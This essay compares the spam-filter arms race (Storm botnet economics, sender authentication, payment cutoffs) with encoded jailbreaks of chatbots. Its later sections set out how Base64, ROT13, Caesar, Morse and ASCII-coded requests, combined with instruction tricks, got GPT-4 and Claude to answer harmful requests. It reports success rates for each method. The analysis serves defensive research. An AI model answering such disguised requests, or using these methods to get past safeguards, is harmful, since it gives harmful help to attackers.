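In spring 2008, a group of computer scientists measured how often that happens. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Some of Storm's computers only relayed instructions to the ones that sent the spam, and the researchers ran eight of these relays themselves. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign came through, they replaced the links in the messages with links to their own copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy worked until a visitor clicked the checkout button, which led to an error page, so nobody could enter card details.

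| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent in 26 days | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4.2 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 12.4 million |

The 28 orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. If the shop kept half, the sender would have earned about $3.90 per million. Hiring someone else's botnet reportedly cost a little under $80 per million at the time, roughly 20 times as much. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves and sending the spam over their own network. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day.

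On average, a spam message pays for itself if

ℓ × *r* × *m* > *k*,

where ℓ is the leak rate, *r* the share of leaked messages that lead to a sale, *m* what the spammer earns from a sale and *k* the cost of sending one message. A better filter reduces ℓ, but a spammer who can send almost for free still makes money at a very low leak rate. Botnets made *k* that small.

Some filters already blocked almost all spam. When the researchers had Storm send the same spam to test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail. Yahoo let through fewer and Hotmail none. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. If every recipient had had Gmail's filter, the campaign would have put about 24,000 messages in inboxes, which could hardly have produced 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, and the researchers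 found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Storm could keep sending to Gmail because the extra messages cost almost nothing and sales to other recipients covered that cost.

These figures come from one botnet and only 28 orders, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. Storm also sent messages inviting people to install its software, which was disguised as an electronic postcard. About one in every 265,000 of these messages led a recipient to run the free program, nearly 50 times the rate at which pill messages led to orders.

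### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, drew on such infiltrations to estimate that spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio could be higher, because the comparison leaves out costs outside the United States and counts revenue rather than profit.

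However, the estimates are rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), whose author discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' side at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67. Part of the cost estimate is the number of messages that get past filters multiplied by the cost of each to its recipient, so it depends heavily on the price put on a few seconds of attention. Rao and Reiley called their total conservative and noted that other authors often cited $50 billion.

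Computing is one of the larger costs. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes Rao and Reiley as saying that mail servers need more than five times the capacity they would need without spam. That is consistent with Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), which puts spam at 80% to 90% of all email in the preceding years. At 80%, a server handles five messages for every wanted one, and at 90% it handles ten.

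Filters also need people to maintain them, such as the developers who kept replacing SpamAssassin's rules. A filter that learns from examples saves much of this work, but it needs fresh labels, which users supply when they report spam. Large providers have an advantage because one recipient's report can protect millions of others. A small organisation has to buy the knowledge gained from those reports or do without it.

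Lost legitimate mail is probably the hardest cost to measure, since people often don't know what they have missed. Spending on filters can increase this loss while reducing the time people spend deleting spam. A simple total of the costs is also misleading, because spending on filters reduces other costs. Rao and Reiley count anti-spam technology as a cost of spam, but say the total would be much higher without it.

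A server can avoid some of the computing by rejecting a sender before it accepts the message. This requires judging who is sending, an approach that was already old and much disputed when botnets became the main source of spam.

### Josephsen's case against judging senders

In *homeless vikings*, written in December 2006, Josephsen, a systems administrator at a web hosting company, described two kinds of spam defense. Content filters judge what a message contains, while delivery countermeasures judge where it comes from or how it arrives. Josephsen thought the content filters were winning and suggested abandoning delivery countermeasures as a dead end.

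Around 2001, developers of content filters began comparing a fingerprint of each message with a shared database of known spam, using a method that tolerated small changes. Spammers responded by adding unique gibberish to every copy and reporting legitimate messages to the database to corrupt it. But Josephsen wrote that spammers had left Bayesian filters "unanswered" in the four years since Graham's article, and that researchers had succeeded against these filters only by training other Bayesian filters for the attack.

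On the delivery side, he repeatedly saw defenses fail because spammers could borrow whatever mark of identity defenders checked. When administrators blocked senders' addresses, spammers forged new ones, and when administrators blocked the spammers' servers, they relayed their mail through other people's. Some systems delivered an unknown sender's message only after the sender replied to a challenge. A hijacked home computer could get around most of these defenses, and by one estimate such computers were sending 80% of spam.

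The newest trick threatened blocklists, which are shared lists of internet addresses known to send spam. Spammers had begun telling the internet's routers that they held a block of unused addresses. They sent spam from these addresses for up to 15 minutes, then withdrew the claim. The addresses had no history, so a blocklist could not include them in advance. Josephsen concluded that any defence relying on internet addresses would fail.

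His view of content filters was too favourable even then. Lowd and Meek had published their good-word attacks a year earlier, and image spam was near its peak. Neither method gave spammers a lasting advantage, though, so his view fit the eventual outcome better than the situation at the time.

The Storm experiment is a fair test of his other prediction, because Storm's operators had tens of thousands of borrowed addresses. The researchers checked these addresses against a widely used blocklist every half hour for part of the campaign. Of the 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Of those, 77% were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. More than three quarters of the computers that never appeared on the list never reported a successful delivery.

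Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of Storm's messages. Blocklists don't explain all of the refusals, since many of the recipient addresses on Storm's lists did not exist. But most domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's messages after it appeared on the blocklist. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam outright, while Gmail accepted much of it and sorted it into the junk folder. Two years after Josephsen's article, large providers were both refusing spam and filtering the mail they accepted, and a sender's address was still useful evidence because the blocklist added most new addresses quickly.

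### Making senders identify themselves

Josephsen was right that an internet address is a poor form of identity. Providers have since relied more on the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, and they use three standards to check it. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain has published. DMARC requires the domain in the address the recipient sees to match one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

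SPF already existed in 2006, and Josephsen counted it among the failures. It broke mail forwarding, and many businesses had expected it to end spam, which it could not do because spammers can register their own domains, publish the right records and pass every check. Authentication only shows which domain is responsible for a message, but this lets a provider record how recipients respond to that domain's mail and use that record to judge later messages.

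Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. Gmail introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Mail from subdomains counts towards the main domain's total, and a sender who reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently.

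Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. Senders must also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. At 5,000 messages a day, those limits are about 5 and 15 reports. Going over 0.3% makes delivery to the inbox less likely and disqualifies the sender from Google's help with delivery problems, but it does not automatically get mail rejected. Failed authentication can lead to rejection, and Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025.

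None of these requirements depends on the words in a message, and any recipient who can read a disguised advertisement can also report it. A spammer could stay below the bulk limit by spreading the mail over many domains. But at Storm's rate of sales, a spammer writing only to Gmail accounts would need to send 5,000 messages a day from each of nearly 2,500 domains to get one order a day, worth about $100. Domains cost up to a dollar each in bulk around 2011, so the spammer would profit only if each domain lasted for weeks before it acquired a bad reputation. Response rates have surely changed since 2008, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

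Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets similar authentication requirements, effective May 5, 2025, for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. Outlook.com first sends messages that don't comply to the junk folder, and may reject them if the sender doesn't fix the problem. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* confirms that Outlook.com now rejects such mail.

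Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the first year of the bulk-sender rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services. The figure also does not measure spam: part of the drop must come from honest senders who set up authentication for mail they were already sending, and some spammers will have done the same.

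The rules also create a new kind of false positive. *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515* (kho_dxc, 2026), a March 2026 post on a Microsoft forum, describes a public service that sends 20,000 to 25,000 notifications a day. Outlook had begun to return many of them because they failed the DKIM check, not because of their wording. This is a single case, but it shows how sender rules move part of the burden of filtering from the mail provider to legitimate senders, who have to maintain their records and signatures or lose mail. This sender at least received an error message, whereas someone whose message lands in a junk folder may never find out.

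### Cutting off the payments

Selling through spam also requires a way to collect payment. In 2011, a team that included some of the researchers who had infiltrated Storm published the results of test purchases from shops advertised in spam. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis. It warned that closing them down would probably not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

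The argument for targeting banks is that they are hard to replace. McCoy and colleagues point out that a spammer can replace a suspended web domain within minutes for a few dollars, while finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks also hold back part of a risky merchant's income, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days, in case customers dispute their payments, so a seller who loses an account may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars with it.

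A company whose products a shop was counterfeiting could put pressure on the shop's bank through Visa or MasterCard. It could place an order, see which bank processed the payment and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs over two years. When a merchant account went out of use, they recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program.

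| Next test purchase | Accounts with no complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through at a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Failed | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints drove sellers to other banks, which was expensive, but most were soon taking payments again. Pharmacy purchases failed slightly less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%), while counterfeit software purchases failed more often after a complaint (6 of 16) than without one (8 of 44). These samples are small, but the sellers' own messages support the difference. One program told its advertisers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A forum member soon reported that all the software programs had shut down.

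McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistence. The complaints covered every software program and every new account it opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept these programs. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable.

Sellers responded with a different kind of disguise, mislabeling their card payments. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacies' transactions had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for closer scrutiny, sellers began to pass off drug sales as cosmetics or groceries. By 2012, around 70% of the most recent transactions had a false code, even though banks risked large fines for miscoding. Some software sellers removed the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits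 of other brands.

The pharmacies also tried to screen out investigators. Fourteen programs telephoned buyers to confirm their orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence. Like spam filters, this screening had false positives. It put off real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. The sellers kept screening anyway. McCoy (2016) describes illicit payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers and combined them with ordinary fraud-detection software.

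### A low leak rate at a continuing cost

By 2023, Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and stopping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Kumaran, a product manager for the service. If both figures describe the same mail, fewer than about 15 million unwanted messages a day were getting through. Kumaran does not explain how Google counts the messages it misses or give a false-positive rate, so the figures don't show how much legitimate mail users lost. The block rate can also rise without any benefit to users if spammers send more crude messages that the filter easily catches and the same number of bad messages still reaches the inbox.

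Spammers have not stopped trying. Josephsen cited an estimate of 55 billion spam messages a day worldwide in 2006, and in 2023 Gmail alone was blocking more than a quarter of that number. Spammers can keep sending because each message costs so little that a few poorly protected recipients are enough to cover the cost of the rest. If a provider relaxed its filters, more spam would get through, which would make spam more profitable and attract more of it. The contest has settled in the sense that neither side gains by stopping, though both still spend money changing their methods.

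Email figures cover only part of all spam, so a falling share of spam in email may reflect better opportunities for spammers elsewhere as well as better filters. A 2012 post on the blog Conversable Economist described signs that the tide might be turning against email spam, but its title raised the question of whether the spam had just moved elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues list search results, blogs and social networks among the other places where the same affiliate programs advertised.

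Language models have also changed one condition behind the early success of content filters. They can cheaply do the rewriting that Graham thought would take AI, and give every recipient a different version. This weakens any filter that relies on wording, but it doesn't help a spammer whose domain has a bad reputation or whose shop cannot find a bank to process its payments. It helps most with frauds that need neither a shop nor a card payment, such as a message from a hijacked account asking a colleague for a password.

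## What the spam record predicts, and on what conditions

Email providers let little spam through, even though they never found a lasting defense against disguised text, partly because they also judged senders. Whether defenses against encoded jailbreaks will achieve the same result depends on how similar the two contests are.

Others have made similar comparisons. In an article republished by 150sec, Gautham Koorma argues that nearly every major kind of attack on spam filters has a modern descendant. He compares the remote images that told spammers which messages had arrived with the test queries that attackers now send to AI services. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) instead use the precedent of memory corruption, in which a bug lets an attacker alter a program's memory and often take over the computer. They predict that attackers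 will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that getting spam past a filter is a clearly defined goal, whereas "harmful" output has no formal definition and a jailbreak can take any form.

### What one attempt is worth

On average, an attacker gains

*p* × *r* × *v* − *c*

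from each attempt. Here *p* is the chance that the attempt gets through, *r* is how useful it is once through, *v* is the value of a complete success and *c* is the cost of trying. For spam, *p* is the leak rate and *r* the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale. For a jailbreak, *r* is the share of the answer's value that survives the model's mistakes in reading the disguise, and *c* includes the work of writing the prompt and the risk of losing an account.

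The numbers in this example are invented, with *v* set at 100:

| Attempt | *p* | *r* | *c* | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Light disguise | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 |
| Heavy disguise | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 | −1 |

The heavy disguise gets through 20 times as often as the plain request but loses money, because the answers are nearly worthless. An experiment that reports only how often a model failed to refuse measures *p* but not *r*. Rando and colleagues say that many automatic graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless.

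### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out in *Adversarial Classification* how a filter's designer should respond to a spammer who makes this kind of calculation. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that, to their knowledge, this paper was the first work in adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to fool.

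In the experiments, the designer gains 1 point for each message the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. The designer loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message the filter blocks, depending on the version of the game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, minus the points deducted for disguising it.

Let *W*(*x*, *x*′) be the cost of changing message *x* into *x*′. If the filter would block *x*, the spammer finds the lowest-cost *x*′ that the filter would let through, and sends it if *W*(*x*, *x*′) is less than 20. Otherwise, the spammer sends *x* unchanged.

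A designer who knows this rule can work backwards from the messages that arrive. The improved filter replaces the ordinary estimate of how likely spam is to look like *x*′ with

P′(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam),

where the sum covers every original message *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′. Since each change costs something, the spammer stops as soon as a message passes. A message that the old filter would barely have passed may therefore look suspicious to the new one.

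Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 points.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
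| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter but did not help against the improved one. Synonyms were harder to counter, and about a third of the spam still got past the improved filter. Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages.

The solution requires strong assumptions. Each player must know the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer must also know exactly how the original filter works. The spammer must always find the best disguise but believe that the designer isn't expecting one. No spammer can have tampered with the training mail, and changing a message in two steps can never cost less than changing it directly. Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers have neither complete knowledge nor an optimal strategy, and may well learn that the filter has changed.

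The solution also covers only one move by each side. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies always exists if the spammer can turn one message into another either at a fixed cost or not at all. But finding that pair requires knowing the probability of every possible message, which neither side does. When they simulated many rounds in which the spammer added words, the contest never settled. Once the spammer used innocent words, the filter began treating them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter was then trained on spam without those words and treated them as innocent again.

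Encodings don't fit this game well, because the game adds up a penalty for each disguised word. A program can encode an entire request about as easily as a single word, so the main limit on an encoding is likely to be a loss of usefulness. The game has no separate term for this, although Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

### Six predictions

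The spam record suggests six predictions about encoded jailbreaks, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. A disguise works while it is new, then counts against its user. Misspelled drug names became stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Fawcett describes filters that removed stray punctuation to recover the word underneath and then counted the punctuation as further evidence of spam. An encoding should also lose its advantage as developers learn about it, until harmful requests written in it get through less often than plain ones. The prediction fails if a well-known encoding still does better than plain wording after several rounds of updates to models and guards.

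2. Old disguises persist beside new ones. Spammers kept sending "V1agra" for years, along with plenty of undisguised spam. When Fawcett tracked words through a year of spam, he found constant, periodic and short-lived patterns overlapping, rather than one topic replacing another. Spammers also combined tricks: notes on a talk by Microsoft's Geoff Hulten, on an Apache wiki, give an average of 1.33 per message in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. Records of real jailbreak attempts would refute the prediction if each new encoding drove out the previous ones.

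3. A disguise can go no further than the reader can decode, and it makes the attempt less useful. Spammers soon gave up typefaces that people could hardly read. With jailbreaks, the encodings that get past refusal most often should also produce worse answers. If those answers are as accurate and complete as the model's answers to plain, harmless questions of similar difficulty, the prediction is wrong.

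4. Attackers move from disguising words to rewording the request or placing it elsewhere. Spammers put their text in pictures or behind links. Graham took the move to links as a sign that filters were winning, because each extra step reduces the number of people who respond. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, show how a defence can force such a move. They trained a spam filter in which no word can count as evidence of innocence, so adding good words has no effect. No spam evaded it that way in their tests, though they warn that such a filter will probably be less accurate on ordinary mail. A spammer would have to remove or rewrite the incriminating words, which is more work. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a request in innocent-sounding language, or one spread over several messages or hidden in a file. The prediction fails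 if most successful jailbreaks still use encodings after developers have learned to handle the known ones.

5. The defender's costs recur, and false positives fall on legitimate users of unusual text. SpamAssassin's developers had to keep replacing their rules, and Graham's filter blocked a real message written in capital letters. For chatbots, the people at risk include programmers who use Base64 and speakers of rarely used languages. A guard that kept its leak rate low for years without updates would refute the part about costs. The part about false positives fails if defences stop harmful encoded requests without blocking harmless text in the same format or language more often than harmless plain English.

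6. The leak rate settles low but above zero, and controls beyond content carry much of the load. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, found that most Bayesian filters stopped improving at about that level. A more complex statistical method did considerably better but fell short of 99.99%. Providers later relied heavily on the sender's identity and reputation. *AI safety is not a model property* makes a similar case for AI, arguing that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. The prediction would be wrong if training and guards alone stopped every attempt by determined testers. It would also be wrong if a large share of attempts kept succeeding despite guards and checks on accounts. Testing it requires the whole system. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that earlier evaluations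 looked only at the model and left out the filters that usually surround it.

These results are harder to measure over time than they were for spam. Guerra and colleagues could run old and new SpamAssassin releases on the same messages. Companies often change their AI systems without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note, so a lower leak rate may come from a patch against one published attack.

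### Where the two contests differ

People did not get much better at reading distorted text while spammers were experimenting with it, so the limit on disguise stayed about the same. But language models keep improving. In the invented example, a model that reads the heavy disguise well enough to raise *r* from 0.05 to 0.6 turns the attacker's average loss of 1 into a gain of 21. Prediction 3 may therefore hold for each model but not for the contest as a whole, because each new generation may read encodings that earlier models could not, and the cycle in prediction 1 would start again with those encodings.

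The same improvement could also help the defender, because the model that reads a jailbreak can refuse it. A spam recipient can recognise a disguised advertisement only after it has passed the filter. If a model refuses requests based on their meaning, better reading raises *r* and lowers *p*. An encoding might then fail on its first day, contrary to prediction 1, and harmless users of unusual text would be at less risk than prediction 5 suggests. Attackers would also have less reason to try encodings before rewording their requests.

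Better reading may not be enough, however. The talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* describes experiments in which models of many sizes learned to detect spam and to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, a skill that could be used to check a chatbot's output. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers had the advantage at every model size studied. When defenders of a spam classifier used twice as much computing to train it against attacks, attackers needed less than twice as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Defenders would gain the advantage in the long run only if larger models and more training kept increasing the extra computing attackers need each time defenders double theirs.

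Rando and colleagues discuss the related argument that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than older attacks because there is some content a model should never produce, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A guard that checks the output has the same difficulty, since each answer may be harmless by itself.

Prediction 2 depends on many targets staying poorly protected, which may not happen with chatbots. Old spam tricks remained worthwhile partly because many recipients had weak filters, and sending to everyone else cost almost nothing. A company can update a chatbot for all its users at once, so no one is left with a version on which an outdated encoding still works. Old encodings may keep working mainly on older models and on models whose developers do little safety training.

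Testing is also easier for a jailbreaker than it was for most spammers, because a chatbot's answer shows at once whether an attempt worked. Spammers needed test accounts or remote images to learn which messages had arrived. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million advertisements past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. They doubted that inconsistent answers would protect a filter, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results.

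A jailbreaker may need only one useful answer. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A leak rate that would satisfy most email users may therefore hardly slow a determined attacker. But the company can see all 300 attempts and close the account, so controls that don't depend on content are important, in line with prediction 6. Closing accounts doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because attackers can test those on their own computers.

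Developers may also respond more slowly than spam filter operators did. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Operators can update a separate guard much more often, even weekly. They need to, because a detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of jailbreaks went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to 5.5% over the next nine months, without anyone trying to evade it. So Prediction 1 may come true faster for guards than for a model's own refusals.

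New examples are also harder to get. Email users report spam that reaches them, but the person who receives the answer to a jailbreak is usually the attacker, who has no reason to report it. Developers can make up for some of this by attacking their own systems before release, as Biggio and Roli recommend, but they can generate examples only in ciphers they know about.

The largest difference may be how much harm one success can do. One early spam filter that Fawcett cites blocked a message only if it was at least 99.9% likely to be spam. If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times worse than refusing a harmless one, the formula for such thresholds gives about 0.1%. The guard should then block even requests that are almost certainly harmless, so the false positives in prediction 5 would be much more common than they were in email.

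High stakes also change what prediction 6 would mean if it came true. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see this progress in typical attacks and barely any against the worst ones. A low leak rate is a good result if each leak does only a little harm, as with spam. For help with a weapon, the comparison with memory corruption may fit better, because a single success can be enough. Williams-King and colleagues illustrate what near-perfect reliability costs with NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines to keep errors down to 0.01 per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software.

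## 2023 and 2024: encoded requests meet safety-trained chatbots

In spring 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether disguised requests could get past safety training (*Jailbroken*, 2023). They proposed two reasons why a chatbot might answer a request that its developers had trained it to refuse, and designed their tests around them. The scores from this study and those that followed over the next year are useful as history, but they don't show how current chatbots behave because developers have since replaced the models tested.

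### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. Wei and colleagues call this problem competing objectives. A common form of reinforcement learning has the conflict built in. It adjusts the model to make the average value of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

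as large as possible. Here *R* scores the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The number β sets how much the model loses by moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely than before, the penalty for that answer is about 6.9β, however good the answer is.

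A model trained this way learns to balance safety against the behaviour it learned earlier. If a user's instructions make a refusal a very unlikely continuation of the text, the model can answer instead. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would have the same problem, because the conflict comes from the training goal and not from a shortage of data.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation, and their main example is Base64. Large models probably learn it in pretraining, while the people who write safety examples have little reason to use it. The model may then follow an encoded request as it would any other instruction. The explanation was a hypothesis because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its training data.

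### Base64 and ROT13 in spring 2023

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half were adapted from Anthropic's safety tests, so the companies had already identified such requests as harmful. The researchers read every response themselves and recorded whether the model gave a harmful, on-topic answer, refused, or did something unclear, such as misreading the request. They did not score answers for accuracy.

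The table gives the percentages of requests that each model answered, refused and responded to unclearly, in that order.

| Format | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 97 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| Vowels removed | 9 / 56 / 34 | 6 / 91 / 3 | 16 / 81 / 3 |
| ROT13 | 6 / 19 / 75 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 16 / 22 / 62 |
| Base64 request only | 0 / 53 / 47 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 9 / 88 / 3 |
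| Base64 request and reply | 3 / 6 / 91 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 34 / 66 / 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost immune to Base64 requests because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered about a third when the reply was also in Base64. It refused the other two thirds, so some of its safety training carried over to Base64. In one published example, GPT-4 decoded a Base64 request, wrote it out in English and then refused it. Wei and colleagues think the format of the reply matters because the first words a model writes influence whether it refuses.

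In ROT13, GPT-4's response was unclear for 20 of the 32 requests. Of the remaining 12, it answered five and refused seven. It answered at a slightly higher rate than in Base64, but the difference means little with so few requests.

The most successful methods combined Base64 with instructions that exploited competing objectives. GPT-4 answered 94% of the requests when the best method was used, and Claude answered 84% with another. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to the same two methods 97% of the time. Wei and colleagues then tried the best methods on 317 new requests, which GPT-4 had written and which neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer in plain form. The highest success rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, so the methods' success was not limited to the first 32 requests.

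Claude v1.3 refused every request that relied on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests. Training against role play had not stopped the other methods, much as a SpamAssassin rule for "Vagira" did not catch other misspellings.

Wei and colleagues also asked each model a harmless question, with the answer "unicorn", in every format. GPT-4 got it right in ROT13 and in all the Base64 tests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got it wrong in all of them, which supports the view that GPT-3.5 Turbo was failing to read the requests. Claude's results are harder to interpret because a wrong answer could come from poor reading or from over-refusal. It refused the harmless question in some of the role-play tests, and it got the question wrong when both request and reply were in Base64, although it had answered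 38% of the harmful requests in that format.

One question is too few to tell these apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the control measured ability, not how often a model refused harmless requests. Later researchers would need many harmless requests in each format to measure that.

### Whether a safeguard must match the model

Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and call this principle safety-capability parity. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had guarded GPT-4, it would have had to judge Base64 requests and replies that it could not read. Human reviewers would have had the same difficulty. The researchers expected the problem to grow, and suggested that GPT-5 might reliably follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not. They also found that GPT-4 and Claude could devise their own encodings,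 which might help attackers but could also give developers training examples.

Later evidence indicates that weak guards do miss encoded requests. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guards on harmful requests in several ciphers, and neither guard blocked more than 2 out of 100 requests in any cipher.

Still, for some encodings, a guard needs access to a request's meaning but does not need to match the model's abilities. A few lines of code can decode Base64, so a guard can judge the decoded text without being able to read Base64. In the earlier experiment with program code and formal logic, a guard caught nearly all the requests it had missed once it received them in plain form. The argument for parity is more convincing for rarely used languages and for encodings that a user makes up, since no short program can translate Zulu. In 2024, developers began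 to build on the idea of decoding requests before judging them.

### Ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested more ciphers on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used 199 requests in each of 11 categories of harm, in Chinese and English. GPT-4 judged whether each response was unsafe, and in the crime category its judgments matched those of human judges about 96% of the time. People also read 50 responses for each cipher and model to check whether they were natural and relevant, a rough measure of whether the model had understood.

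These are the English results for the crime category. A dash means that the model produced hardly any valid responses.

| Cipher | Valid responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Valid responses, GPT-4 | Unsafe responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsafe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Caesar (shifted alphabet) | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
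| ASCII codes (a number for each letter) | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not converse in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, so neither worked against it. GPT-4 could converse in both and gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. When requests were written in ASCII codes, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe responses 23.7% of the time across all 11 categories, and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time.

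Each encoded request also came with introductory text and a few harmful worked examples. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe responses fell to 39.7% in Morse, 25.6% in Caesar and 2% in ASCII codes. When they left the requests in plain English with similar surrounding text, GPT-4 responded unsafely to 70.9% with harmful examples and 1% with harmless ones. So the surrounding text accounts for much of the headline result, and for nearly all of it with ASCII codes. The Morse and Caesar results with harmless examples are better evidence that a cipher itself weakens refusal.

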